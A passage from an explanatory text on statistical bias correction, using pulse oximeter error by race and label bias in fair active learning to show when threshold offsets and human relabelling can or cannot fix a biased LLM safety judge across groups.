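The higher cutoff nearly equalizes detection, but Black patients then get 60% more false alarms than White patients. No pair of cutoffs equalized both detection and false alarms between the two groups. Detection is poor in every row partly because the cutoffs are so close to the 88% level that defines low oxygen.

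An offset could still be an improvement, since some doctors would accept extra false alarms in return for fewer missed cases. Judging by the results, though, it would not be a repair, because the device would still be less informative for Black patients.

The right offset also depends on the reading. The gap in average error between Black and White patients was 0.93 points at readings of 97% or more, but about 1.7 points at readings from 87 to 96%, where treatment decisions are made. A single offset based on the overall averages would therefore be too small in that lower range.

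Patwari and colleagues suggest that the spread is wider because melanin makes the signal noisier, and because the category "Black" combines people with small and large errors. An offset by race would therefore overcorrect for some patients and undercorrect for others. An offset by measured skin tone might avoid that mismatch, but it would not reduce the noise.

For Asian patients, an offset of about one point brought detection and false alarms close to those of White patients. This result is uncertain because the database had only about a twentieth as many pairs from Asian patients, but it suggests that offsets can work when two groups differ mainly in their average error. The same condition applies to an LLM judge that gives scores. A lower threshold for flagging Group B's outputs can correct scores that are consistently too lenient, but if the scores don't separate safe outputs from unsafe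 ones in that group, a lower threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms.

### When the trusted labels share the judge's error

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Suppose the people who label Group B overlook exactly the same unsafe outputs as the judge, and so mark only 6% of the group's outputs as unsafe. Both the correction formula and prediction-powered inference would then estimate an unsafe rate of 6%, which is much further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure of 10.5%.

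More labels make this wrong estimate look more certain. If the evaluator simply counts the labels, the margin of error is about 6.6 points with 50 labels, so the interval still includes the true 10%. The margin shrinks to 1.5 points with 920 labels and 0.5 with 9,200, and both of those intervals exclude the true value.

Li and colleagues found that a measured gap shrank as the true gap grew, both in their work on biased tweet labels and in a simulation with American income records. In the income data, about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. They treated income as a biased stand-in for a quality that men and women possess equally, such as skill. To create the "true" labels, they changed enough of the women's labels from low to high that the same share of both sexes was labeled high.

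They then trained a model with fair active learning, which chooses the next cases to label partly to reduce the gap between groups. It started with 10 labelled people and added up to 200. The model was more accurate for women when judged by recorded income, and the gap shrank as labels accumulated. But it was less accurate for women when judged by the constructed truth, and that gap grew. Because the truth was assumed, the simulation shows how the failure can happen, not how often it does.

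Biased labels are a particular danger for sampling by group. Another method that Li and colleagues examined collects new labels for whichever group has the lower measured accuracy. When the labels are biased, it can use the limited labels on the group the model already serves better.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that an evaluator can in principle correct for labellers' mistakes too, and recover the judge's true error rates, if the labellers' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. Careless mistakes meet the second condition, since a tired labeller is no more likely to make a mistake where the judge does. The correction fails if the labellers and the judge share a prejudice or are both ignorant of a dialect, because they then make mistakes on the same items.

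The evaluator therefore needs some labels from people who are unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as speakers of the dialect or specialists in the subject. In the tweet experiment, the better labels came from workers who had instructions to consider context as well as particular words. A few such labels may be enough to reveal a problem. If the usual labellers mislabel 4% of Group B's outputs, as in the example above, a random sample of 100 outputs from that group would contain about four of these errors, with a 98% chance of at least one, for better-informed people to find when they relabel it.
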